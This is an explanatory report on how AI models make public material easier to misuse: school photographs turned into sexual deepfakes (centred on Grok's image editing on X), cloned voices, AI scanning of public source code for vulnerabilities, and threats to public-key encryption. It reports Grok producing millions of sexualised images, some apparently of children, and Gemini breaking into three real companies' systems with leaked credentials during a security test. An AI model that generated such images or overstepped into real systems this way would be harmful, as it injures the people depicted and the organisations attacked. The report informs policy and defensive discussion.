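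Zhang and colleagues had surprising success with a much simpler method, a visible watermark saying that geolocation was not allowed. Both the chatbots and their own agent declined to guess where the marked pictures were taken. The watermark protects a picture only from a model that obeys it, and an attacker may be able to crop it out or paint over it first.

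## Portraits turned into sexual images

In late 2025, criminals took pupils' photographs from a British school's website, sent altered versions to the school and threatened to spread them unless it paid. Police asked the IWF to help block the images, and its analysts confirmed about 150 as child sexual abuse material, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026). The case became public on 8 May 2026. PetaPixel reports that the IWF knew of other British cases in which someone had manipulated photographs from school websites or social media accounts.

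Schools had received a warning before the blackmail attempt. In June 2025 the IWF and the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime in Britain, sent a guide to 38,000 professionals and partners who work with children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Professionals working with children given ‘vital guidance’* (2025) described how offenders use such images for blackmail and how easily someone could make them with a phone app. But the announcement focused on how to respond to an incident and contained little about the photographs already on school websites. In a 2024 NCA survey, 26% of the education practitioners who responded did not know that AI-generated abuse images were illegal.

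### From hundreds of pictures to one

Around 2018, someone who wanted a convincing fake of a particular person usually had to train a model on hundreds or thousands of pictures of that person's face from different angles. This also took a powerful graphics card, many hours of computing and some skill at hiding the flaws. Most schoolchildren, unlike actors and singers, did not have enough pictures online.

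The fakes from that period showed relatively few people. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) cites academic research on one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that an app built only to undress women in photographs appeared around 2019. Today's general image models can make almost any change a user describes, without being trained on each person separately. They have already learned from enormous numbers of pictures how faces, bodies, clothes and light usually look, so the user needs to supply only one photograph of the person and a sentence describing the change. The model invents whatever the photograph doesn't show.

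The image can humiliate the person even though the body is invented, because viewers recognise the face and may not realise that the rest is false. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation used to spot many AI images by their overly polished look, but the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* found that this no longer worked in 2025.

Better models have therefore made fakes cheaper and more convincing, and removed most of the skill needed to make them. The models also need fewer photographs of a person, which may matter most for children, who had been fairly safe because few photographs of each child were public.

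It is hard to say how often people now use ordinary photographs in this way, because counts of AI-generated abuse material depend partly on where analysts look and include images that did not start from an innocent photograph. The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, the National Crime Agency reports. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen. But the IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

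Reports from children who recognise themselves are more direct evidence. Report Remove, a British service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counted 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed illegal images in 268 of the 420 reports and 221 of the 397. Some of the increase may be because more children know about the service, and children may sometimes be wrong about whether an image is fake.

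### Grok's picture editing on X

Something close to a natural experiment in access took place on the social network X between 29 December 2025 and 14 January 2026. People had been posting pictures of themselves there for years, and some other users presumably wanted to see them undressed. Then it became very easy to turn those pictures into sexual images, and about two weeks later it became harder again.

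On 29 December, X began letting users alter photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. Users could reply to someone's picture with a request, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on.

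Three groups then estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Conger and colleagues did so for the New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, drew a random sample from 4.6 million images, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the CCDH's counts. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, gives the third estimate in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

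| | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

The first two totals differ partly because CCDH included men and children and covered two more days. It also used a broad definition of sexualized images, which included people in swimwear. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the images in CCDH's total were of women, which is close to the other total.

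CCDH also estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. It extrapolated this figure from 101 images in the sample, each representing about 231 on X. The true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, and mistakes in judging age or content could make the estimate less accurate still.

Neither estimate shows how many people had their photographs altered without their consent. CCDH did not examine the original pictures or the users' requests, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a picture or made the image from a description alone, whether the original was already sexual, or whether the person in it had agreed. The New York Times used two AI models to classify finished images and checked a selection by hand, which doesn't answer those questions either.

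AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and found that 95% of mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts. Simple requests worked, so users didn't need to get around any safeguards. In *Grok'd*, the non-profit organisation CIR looked at 1,625 abusive requests and found that 72% concerned images of women, and that nearly all of those were sexual. Because CIR looked only at abusive requests, its figures cannot show what share of all Grok's images were abusive.

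On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. Before then, verified users had made 22% of the requests that produced images, according to AI Forensics. If they had continued at the same rate, the restriction would have cut the total by 78%, but it didn't block any type of request from subscribers. Yet by 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal clothing. Users may have been losing interest, but that would more likely reduce the number of requests than the share that were sexual. X had probably begun to block some requests before it announced a wider ban in mid-January.

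The effect of easier access is hard to separate from other influences in this episode, because Musk's post gave the feature huge publicity and the public replies showed other users what to ask for. But the material was the same before and after, and the changes in output followed changes in what X allowed. This is strong evidence that the difficulty of making such images had been holding many people back.

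The ban also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis afterwards, but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that the website was still hosting these deepfakes in June 2026, and that they disappeared after journalists asked about them.

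### Blocking images and banning tools

In the British school case, the IWF turned each of the roughly 150 images into a hash, a digital fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Technology companies check files against a list of these hashes and can block a match without anyone looking at the image again. Report Remove can use the same method before an image has spread.

This works well against a fixed set of images, but an attacker who still has the original photograph can generate a new image with a different fingerprint. That takes almost no effort, while defenders must find and assess each new image before they can block it. Blocking also depends on companies checking the list, so it cannot stop a blackmailer from emailing an image directly to parents.

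The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours when the person shown reports that they did not consent to publication. The FTC (2026) has enforced the removal rule since 19 May 2026 and was still inviting complaints in September through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering tools that undress people in photographs, with possible penalties of $53,088 per violation. The FTC told these companies that they appeared to lack a process for requesting removal, but it did not treat the tools themselves as illegal in the letters.

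In June 2026 the US Justice Department also seized websites that had published forged nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Minnesota has gone further and banned the technology. Its legislators approved the ban by 197 votes to 1, and xAI sued on 27 July 2026, a few days before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused on 4 September to suspend the law during the case, and by then Grok had already changed in the state, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). One of the judge's reasons was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it did not really fear irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

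That ruling left the constitutional question open. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees that people should shun such apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. A ban based on what software can do may also cover general editing tools with many lawful uses. If courts narrow the law for that reason, it may cover only products sold for undressing people, and not general chatbots like the one in the Grok episode.

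British law already prohibited the images in the school case because it bans sexual images of children however they are made. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, also addresses the tools. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that section 99 makes it an offence to supply AI tools for creating fake nude images, and that section 100 requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a further offence covering AI models optimised to make child abuse images.

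DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions of the Act took effect on 29 June, although Kingsley Napley, a law firm, had expected the Act to take effect that day. The remaining provisions need further regulations, so a school or victim cannot assume that the new duties on toolmakers and platforms already apply.

The EU's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that legislators had pushed for the ban since the Grok scandal and that the European Parliament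 refused to accept a deal without it. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The EU ban treats general models differently from specialised apps. A provider may still sell a system that could make such images if it has adequate safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The law firm Cooley says that the safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse and that the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such images. The ban is three days old as of 5 December 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

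A country can enforce a ban against companies that have customers and assets there, and those companies supply the tools that are easiest to use. A criminal who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. Still, the Grok episode suggests that removing the easiest tool would prevent much of the abuse, since many of the people who used Grok this way presumably would not have looked for another tool.

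### Taking down school photographs

After the school case became public, British child safety experts and the NCA recommended that schools remove identifiable pictures of children from their websites and social media, or consider not using them at all, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows* (2026).

The detailed guidance is less absolute. The UK Online Harms Early Warning Working Group's *Protecting your setting's images from AI manipulation and abuse*, drafted by police and child protection organisations, advises schools to consider first whether they need pictures of children. If they do, it recommends photographing pupils from a distance or over the shoulder, leaving out names, lowering the resolution and restricting who can see the pictures. It also recommends removing metadata, although a model may still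 infer the location from what the photograph shows. It suggests that schools check their published pictures every term or twice a year, and replace those of pupils who have left. If blackmailers contact the school, it should not reply, but should preserve the evidence, take down the original photographs and call the police.

Other agencies gave similar advice. England's Department for Education told school leaders to reconsider how they share images publicly. In the June revision of their guide, *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), the National Crime Agency and Internet Watch Foundation ask schools to explain AI misuse to parents before seeking their consent for photographs. In July the two organisations began a campaign advising parents to share family pictures only with selected people and to reconsider any consent they had given.

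Removing photographs from a school's website helps protect the school against blackmail by strangers. The website brings together many children's faces and the name of an institution that might pay to protect them. Without the photographs, a criminal would have to find the pupils' own accounts and work out which school each one attends, which is still possible but takes more work per target. If criminals move on to a school that has kept its gallery, some of the harm may be shifted to that school rather than prevented.

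When making a fake required hundreds of pictures, a school that reduced its collection from 20 pictures of each child to two would have made the attacker's job harder. Now one clear picture is enough, so a child stays exposed until the school removes the last clear one. Replacing every clear portrait with a view from behind would protect children more than deleting most of the portraits.

A student who wants a picture of a classmate can take one instead of finding it online. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, received more than 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff. Almost all involved pictures from the schools' websites or social media, which suggests that taking those pictures down would have removed the usual source. But the people running the accounts were often believed to be current or former students, who could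 have photographed a teacher themselves. Much of the reported material was mockery, such as face swaps and fake dance videos. This material can cause distress, but Australian law may not let eSafety order its removal if it is not sexual.

Search engines, web archives, parents and data collectors may have copied a photograph years before the school deletes it, and they may not learn of the deletion. A face also stays recognisable for years, so someone can still use a picture of an 11-year-old to make an illegal image after that child has grown up. Removal protects new pupils best, because nobody has copied their pictures yet. For pupils already in the gallery, it mainly prevents further copying.

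The guidance also mentions software that "immunises" a photograph by adding changes meant to disrupt AI editing. These changes have to work against models released after the school publishes the picture, and nobody can add stronger protection to a copy that an attacker has already saved. Lowering the resolution has a similar weakness, since better models may need less detail.

Schools have to weigh these benefits against the loss of pictures that celebrate what children do. Music Mark, a British music education association, hopes in *New Guidance released on Child Safety and AI Image Manipulation* (2026) that schools can protect pupils while continuing to celebrate their participation. A child who wins a prize or sings in a concert may want people to see it, and families who can't attend may rely on the photographs. Sharing photographs in closed groups preserves some of this, but every member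 can still save a copy, and prospective families can't see them.

The risk to any one school also appears small so far. The UK Safer Internet Centre said in May that such attacks did not yet seem widespread, although the organisations behind the guidance thought it "only a matter of time" before more schools became targets. Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online* reported that Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises more than 1,300 schools, had been "absolutely inundated" with questions but had not yet needed to help a school that had received a threat. Claire Archibald, a specialist at the firm, opposed a "sweeping removal of all imagery" and urged schools to think about why they publish each picture.

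On this evidence, removing close portraits and names seems worthwhile, because other pictures can serve most of the same purposes. Cedars Upper School in Bedfordshire already tends to photograph its younger pupils from behind or over the shoulder while they work. Schools would lose more by removing every picture that includes a pupil, and doing so would add less protection, since an attacker can do little with a distant figure whose face isn't visible.

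### Public recordings and cloned voices

Recorded voices have become dangerous in much the same way. Copying a particular voice well once required hours of clean recordings, which few people outside broadcasting had made. In 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate an unfamiliar voice from a three-second sample, so a short public video of someone speaking may now be enough. A fraudster can use the copy to phone a relative, pretend to be in trouble and ask for money. The fraudster still needs to know whom to call, which an automated dossier can help with, and how to collect the payment. The EU's new ban covers sexual audio but not voices cloned for this kind of fraud. Withdrawing recordings from public view would protect even fewer people than withdrawing photographs does, because a fraudster can also record a voice by calling its owner.

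## Public source code searched for vulnerabilities

Programmers who publish source code, the text that makes up a program, usually want strangers to read it. An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share the code. Much of this code is stored on the website GitHub in repositories, which are folders that also record every past change.

Publishing code also exposes its vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another patient's records. Many programmers long believed that open code was still safer, because more people can look for mistakes, including experts the owner could never afford to hire, and one fix protects everyone who uses the program. Attackers can read the code too, but searching a large program closely took so much expert time that few programs were worth the effort.

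A model can read a whole codebase cheaply. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from the British government, describes a month in which nine public organisations used frontier models to scan government code that was already public. The scans produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding. The worst flaws would have let an outsider get past a login or run programs on a government service. The teams fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

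An attacker would have paid similar fees for the same scan. A usable way into a system would cost more than £32, because that figure excludes the cost of staff who checked the results, and because other protections already covered some of the flaws. Still, the fixed cost of an attack has fallen. If finding a flaw and building the attack costs £10,000 and the average profit per victim is £1, the attacker needs 10,000 victims to break even. If the cost falls to £100, the attacker needs only 100, so programs with far fewer users become worth searching.

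### Cal.com and Claude Mythos Preview

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, published its code for five years. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it would stop. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Pumfleet gave security as the only reason. Pumfleet wrote that breaking into an application used to take a highly skilled hacker a lot of time, but now anyone could point AI at an open codebase and scan it systematically. Publishing the code was increasingly like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Commercial AI scanners didn't settle whether the code was safe, because each found different flaws.

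Pumfleet's main example was a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel, the core of an operating system known for its security. AI found the flaw and wrote working exploits (programs that use it to attack a system) within hours. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The example also weakens the older case for openness, because the flaw remained for 27 years in code that anyone could read.

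Anthropic had given a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work through Project Glasswing. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) summarises a test of the model by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did about as well. The test shows that models can carry out long attacks, but it does not show how much an attacker gains from having the source code.

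Cal.com still offers an open edition called Cal.diy, but the company has rewritten the login and data handling in the product it runs. According to It's FOSS, Cal.diy also lacks business features such as team accounts. Mann, in *Cal.diy*, quotes the project's warning that it is only for personal, non-production use. Claw Times reports that companies already running their own copies of the commercial edition will get access to the private code.

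It's FOSS questions whether AI caused the change or was a convenient excuse for a business decision. The announcement can't settle that, since a company with either motive could have written it. FOSS Force reported that Pumfleet had also declared open source "dead" on LinkedIn, though Cal.com said in the announcement that it hoped to return to open source one day. There is no sign so far that it has. OpenAlternative's *Cal.com*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, still presents Cal.diy as the community edition.

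### NHS England's private repositories

On 29 April 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, sent its staff new guidance on source code. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the guidance's central rule that, from 11 May, "all source code repositories must be private by default". Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption, which only an internal engineering board could approve.

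According to the guidance, public repositories reveal design decisions and configuration details as well as code, and new models such as Mythos can take in and reason about all of this at scale. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of the new models.

Mythos may have played a more direct part in the closure. Willison (2026) writes that the closure followed vulnerabilities reported to NHS England through Project Glasswing, as do Kimmich and John. But NHS England had not published a threat model for its decision, so outsiders could not judge how serious the reports were. NHS England may also have started moving away from open source before Mythos. In December 2025, it removed its open-source policy pages from its websites and described the removal as a regular clean-up.

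Estimates of how many repositories had been closed by 17 May ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. For scale, a directory page titled *NHS England* lists 1,287 repositories, of which 371 are active. Saif Abed, a health security consultant, told Digital Health News that closing them was a sensible temporary step, but that he expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and pay for a plan to deal with it.

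Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found no sign by 23 November that the restriction had been reversed. Since May, about a third of the repositories in four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view, at least 152 of them after the start of September. The missing repositories included code for vaccination services and for calculating health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for governments to publish their code, but the count comes from a list that anyone can check.

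Other public bodies kept publishing their code. In September, Britain's housing ministry released as open source the code of its system for managing data on homes for Ukrainian refugees (Stevens, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA advised federal agencies to check code for passwords, encryption keys and internal system details before publishing it (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, 2026).

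### How much closing the code hides

Three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets technology standards for the British government, advised departments to keep code open by default. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, accepts that public code lets attackers search for flaws faster and with less guesswork, and that AI may increase this advantage. But GDS considers the advantage small compared with the danger from the flaws themselves and from slow repairs. Attackers can also test a running website or take apart a finished program without seeing the source code.

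GDS allows exceptions. A department that wants to close some code should name the attacker, explain what the attacker would gain from its publication and describe a realistic path to harm, then review the decision periodically. If a team can't maintain a system safely, GDS wants managers to find the staff for it or retire it. It warns that making the code private can make repairs seem less urgent, and that reopening becomes harder over time as teams stop preparing their work for outside readers.

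The guidance doesn't measure how much source code helps an attacker. Nor is there good evidence for the opposite view, that open applications are easier to exploit. Claw Times quotes the head of Hex Security as saying they are five to ten times easier, but cites no study to support the number. A fair test would have the same model attack the same programs with and without their source code, and compare the flaws it found and the cost of finding them.

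Terence Eden, who once led open technology policy at NHSX, a former NHS technology unit, objected that it was too late to hide the code. Eden wrote on the blog shkspr.mobi that others had already copied all of it, and that AI companies might hold copies too. Eden helped back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow anyone to republish them. A volunteer known as Jonty keeps public copies of withdrawn government code. List (2026) looked through that collection in *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* and found mostly web code, data analysis and miscellaneous code.

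Making code private doesn't remove copies that other people already have, as with the school photographs. But programs change more than faces do, so if NHS England keeps rewriting a service in private, the public copy will match it less and less. Closing the code therefore protects new work best and does almost nothing for an old program that nobody changes.

Eden also pointed out that most NHS repositories contain things like data sets, guidance and page designs, which could hardly lead to a security incident. That is a strong objection to closing all of them. Eden's other example, the NHS contact-tracing app, is weaker evidence. Publishing its code during the pandemic caused no security incidents, but attackers didn't yet have models that could search code the way today's can.

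The argument that AI works just as well on closed software depends on where the software runs. If people install a program on their own computers, attackers can reverse-engineer it. If a service runs only on its owner's servers, attackers can only send requests and study the replies, so hiding the source hinders them more. Cal.com's hosted service is closer to the second case, although customers with their own copies can read the private code.

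Public repositories can also contain working passwords, which an attacker can use without finding a flaw in the code. The security company ControlPlane used Claude models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 British public bodies and found leaked credentials or other weaknesses in two thirds of them, according to Kobie (2026), in *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases*. One working login belonging to the Planning Inspectorate had been visible for 18 months, apparently without any helpful outside reviewer spotting it.

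Willison reports that during a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies, two of them with credentials it had found in a public repository. It stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Making a repository private doesn't help once someone has copied a password from it, so the owner has to cancel the password.

### Sharing the cost of the search

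If attackers can pay to have software searched for flaws, its owner can try to stay safe by spending more on searching than they do. Simon Willison argues that this makes open source more valuable, because everyone who uses an open library can share the cost of auditing it, while the maker of a closed program must pay for the whole search. If 1,000 companies split a £13,000 audit equally, each pays £13.

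Outside audits of public code work best for widely used components. A hospital has little reason to pay for an audit of another hospital's booking system, even if it can read the code. Even users of a popular library may wait for someone else to pay, so a foundation or a large company often has to organise the work.

Some large audits are already happening. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, joined Project Glasswing and scanned its code with Mythos 5. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that the scans found critical flaws with few false alarms, and that each finding came with a draft fix. Publishing code openly helped the British government's scanning project, because departments could send AI companies the code they had already published with little extra review.

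Defenders of Cal.com's decision can reply that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the maintainers have to fix all of them. Suppose a program has 100 usable flaws, and the maintainers have a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. If the chances are independent, the maintainers have only about a 37% chance of fixing all 100 in time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 20 flaws, the chance is about 82%.

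Closed programs face the same problem, but outsiders may be able to find fewer of their flaws. Cal.com's experience with scanners strengthens the reply. If every model found the same flaws, an owner who scanned first could fix whatever an attacker would find. But Cal.com's scanners found different flaws, so a clean result from one is weak evidence that another would find nothing.

Sharing the search also doesn't guarantee help with the repairs. Willison and a colleague, Alex Garcia, audited Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data, with three frontier models and then spent almost a week on the fixes. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, wrote in August that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention.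 Other people had done the searching for the useful reports, but the maintainer still had to do most of the remaining work.

### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

Fixes to open-source programs are also public. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they install the new version. Working out an attack from a fix used to take skill and time, which gave many users a chance to update first.

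Suppose developers post a fix on day 0, release the new version on day 7, and a hospital installs it on day 14. If an attacker needs ten days to turn the fix into an attack, the hospital is exposed for four days. If a model does it in ten minutes, the hospital is exposed for almost two weeks, even though it updates just as quickly.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw something close to this in August 2026. According to Willison, developers of OCaml software shared a fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days, and planned to release it within a week or two. About ten minutes after they shared it, a website began receiving probes for the kind of flaw they were fixing. Madhavapeddy then showed that an AI agent could find a flaw from a very small hint. Claude Fable refused the task, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight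 model, instead.

The speed suggests that automated systems were watching public repositories. But websites receive many automated probes, so the timing could be a coincidence, and a probe does not mean that an attack succeeded.

The language PHP, which runs a huge number of websites, provides a fuller timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz Research finds a serious flaw with the help of AI models |
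| 20–21 August | Wiz confirms that it can attack two popular website systems, Drupal and WordPress |
| 24 August | Wiz reports the problem to PHP's security team |
| 21 September | PHP acknowledges the reports and starts work on a coordinated fix |
| 20 October | Identifying numbers for two flaws leak, and a security firm mistakenly posts a video of an attack |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes a day early, with exploits already circulating |

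Wiz got from the flaw to a confirmed attack in one day, while PHP released a fix 58 days after the report. After the leak, attackers had exploits before most users could have updated. BriefTea's *32 UK government websites taken offline over serious flaw in PHP code* summarises reports that Amazon saw attempted attacks after the leak. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had no indication that anyone had broken into the government sites.

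Attackers needed only hints in the PHP case, because the video gave few technical details and the fix was not yet out. Public source code probably made those hints more useful, because attackers could search it for the flaw. This is a reason to close the code of a hosted service, whose owner can fix it without showing outsiders what changed. Closing the code helps less for software that people install, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program itself. Neither incident shows how long attackers typically take.

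Some fixes are visible for much longer before they reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where developers fixed a flaw in the version they were working on but not in a released version. Attackers can compare the two versions to look for missing fixes. Bressers says these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

Updating immediately is also risky, because criminals sometimes take over a programmer's account and publish a malicious new version. Willison recommends waiting a few days before installing updates, in the hope that someone else will notice the problem first. But waiting gives attackers more time to exploit the vulnerabilities that genuine fixes reveal. Owners may need to install urgent security fixes at once and delay only other updates, though an attacker could label a malicious version as an urgent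 fix.

### Reported flaws, attacks and repairs

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that attackers exploit a steady share of the vulnerabilities, about 1.4%.

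That share amounts to roughly 1,400 exploited flaws. If the share was the same in 2025, attackers exploited about 700 or fewer flaws that year, so the number still about doubled. As far as anyone knows, though, attackers left nearly all the newly recorded flaws alone. Many may have been of little use to them, and others may have required further work that AI had not made easy enough.

The figures don't separate open programs from closed ones, so they can't show whether closing code would have prevented any attacks. They also leave out flaws that only attackers know about. They mostly cover products that many organisations use, so a flaw in a single NHS service may never appear in them.

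Repairs are further behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may have been recent, minor or already repaired without an update to the ledger.

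This backlog is a better argument for temporarily closing code than the number of recorded vulnerabilities is. If an attacker's model can find the same flaws, open code is exposed until they are repaired. Closing the code might delay attackers, but not for long if copies are already public. Kimmich and John also note that open-weight models were only four or five months behind the frontier in July. The ledger can't show whether owners of closed code repair flaws any faster.

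NHS England could use that time to scan and repair its systems in private. The government is already doing more of this work. A trial called Project Dromos found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments (Chapman, 2026, *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). Once a team has repaired a service, the team has less reason to keep the code private, and there was little reason to close most of the NHS repositories that Eden described.

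## Published keys and recorded encrypted messages

Encryption can fail even when the software has no bugs, if someone finds a faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. Cryptographers had been preparing for this for decades, and had standardised replacements for the most exposed methods before AI models began to find weaknesses in those methods.

### How one key can be public

In public-key encryption, each user publishes one of two linked keys and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a code. The holder can also sign a file with the secret key, and anyone can check this digital signature with the public key.

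A public key contains enough information to work out the secret key, but the calculation takes too long. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, the secret key depends on two prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. It is easy to multiply 61 by 53 and get 3,233, but someone who sees only 3,233 has to search for the factors. When the product has 617 digits, a common size, no published method could find the factors in a useful time on any existing computer.

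Many newer systems use elliptic curves. The owner computes the public key, a point on a curve, by repeating an operation a secret number of times. For 256-bit curves such as P-256, the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about 10¹⁶ years. If someone found an attack that took 2⁶⁴ steps, the same computers would finish in about five hours. Cryptographers can thus quantify this form of practical obscurity, but only against the methods they know about.

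### What attackers can collect

Public keys are available to everyone by design. A website presents its key in a certificate, a file signed by a certification authority to confirm that the key belongs to that site. Some Bitcoin addresses contain the owner's public key, and others reveal it once the owner spends from them. An attacker who worked out the matching secret keys could impersonate the website or take the coins. Owners can prevent this if they replace the key or move the coins first.

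Unlike published keys, encrypted messages aren't public, but an internet provider, or an intelligence agency with access to a cable, can record them in transit. The recording usually includes the exchange in which two computers agreed on a key, so anyone who later breaks that exchange can read everything that followed, even if the key has since been changed. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones, warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries were already doing it.

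### Mosca's inequality

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on. Nobody has built one that large. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first in 2024. These methods, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones.

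Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, proposed a simple test of whether defenders are starting early enough. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the years needed to change systems, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. Some secrets will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose *x* is 10, *y* is 5 and *z* is 12. A message sent just before the change, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. Attackers can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for three years. The table gives the years of exposure for messages sent at different times, with two smaller values of *z* for comparison.

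| Message sent | Must stay secret until | *z* = 12 | *z* = 8 | *z* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | Year 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Today | Year 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| In year 2 | Year 12 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| In year 5 | Year 15 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

When *z* is 12, defenders can still avoid all exposure by changing their systems within two years. Once *z* falls below *x*, some messages that attackers have already recorded will become readable too early, however fast defenders work.

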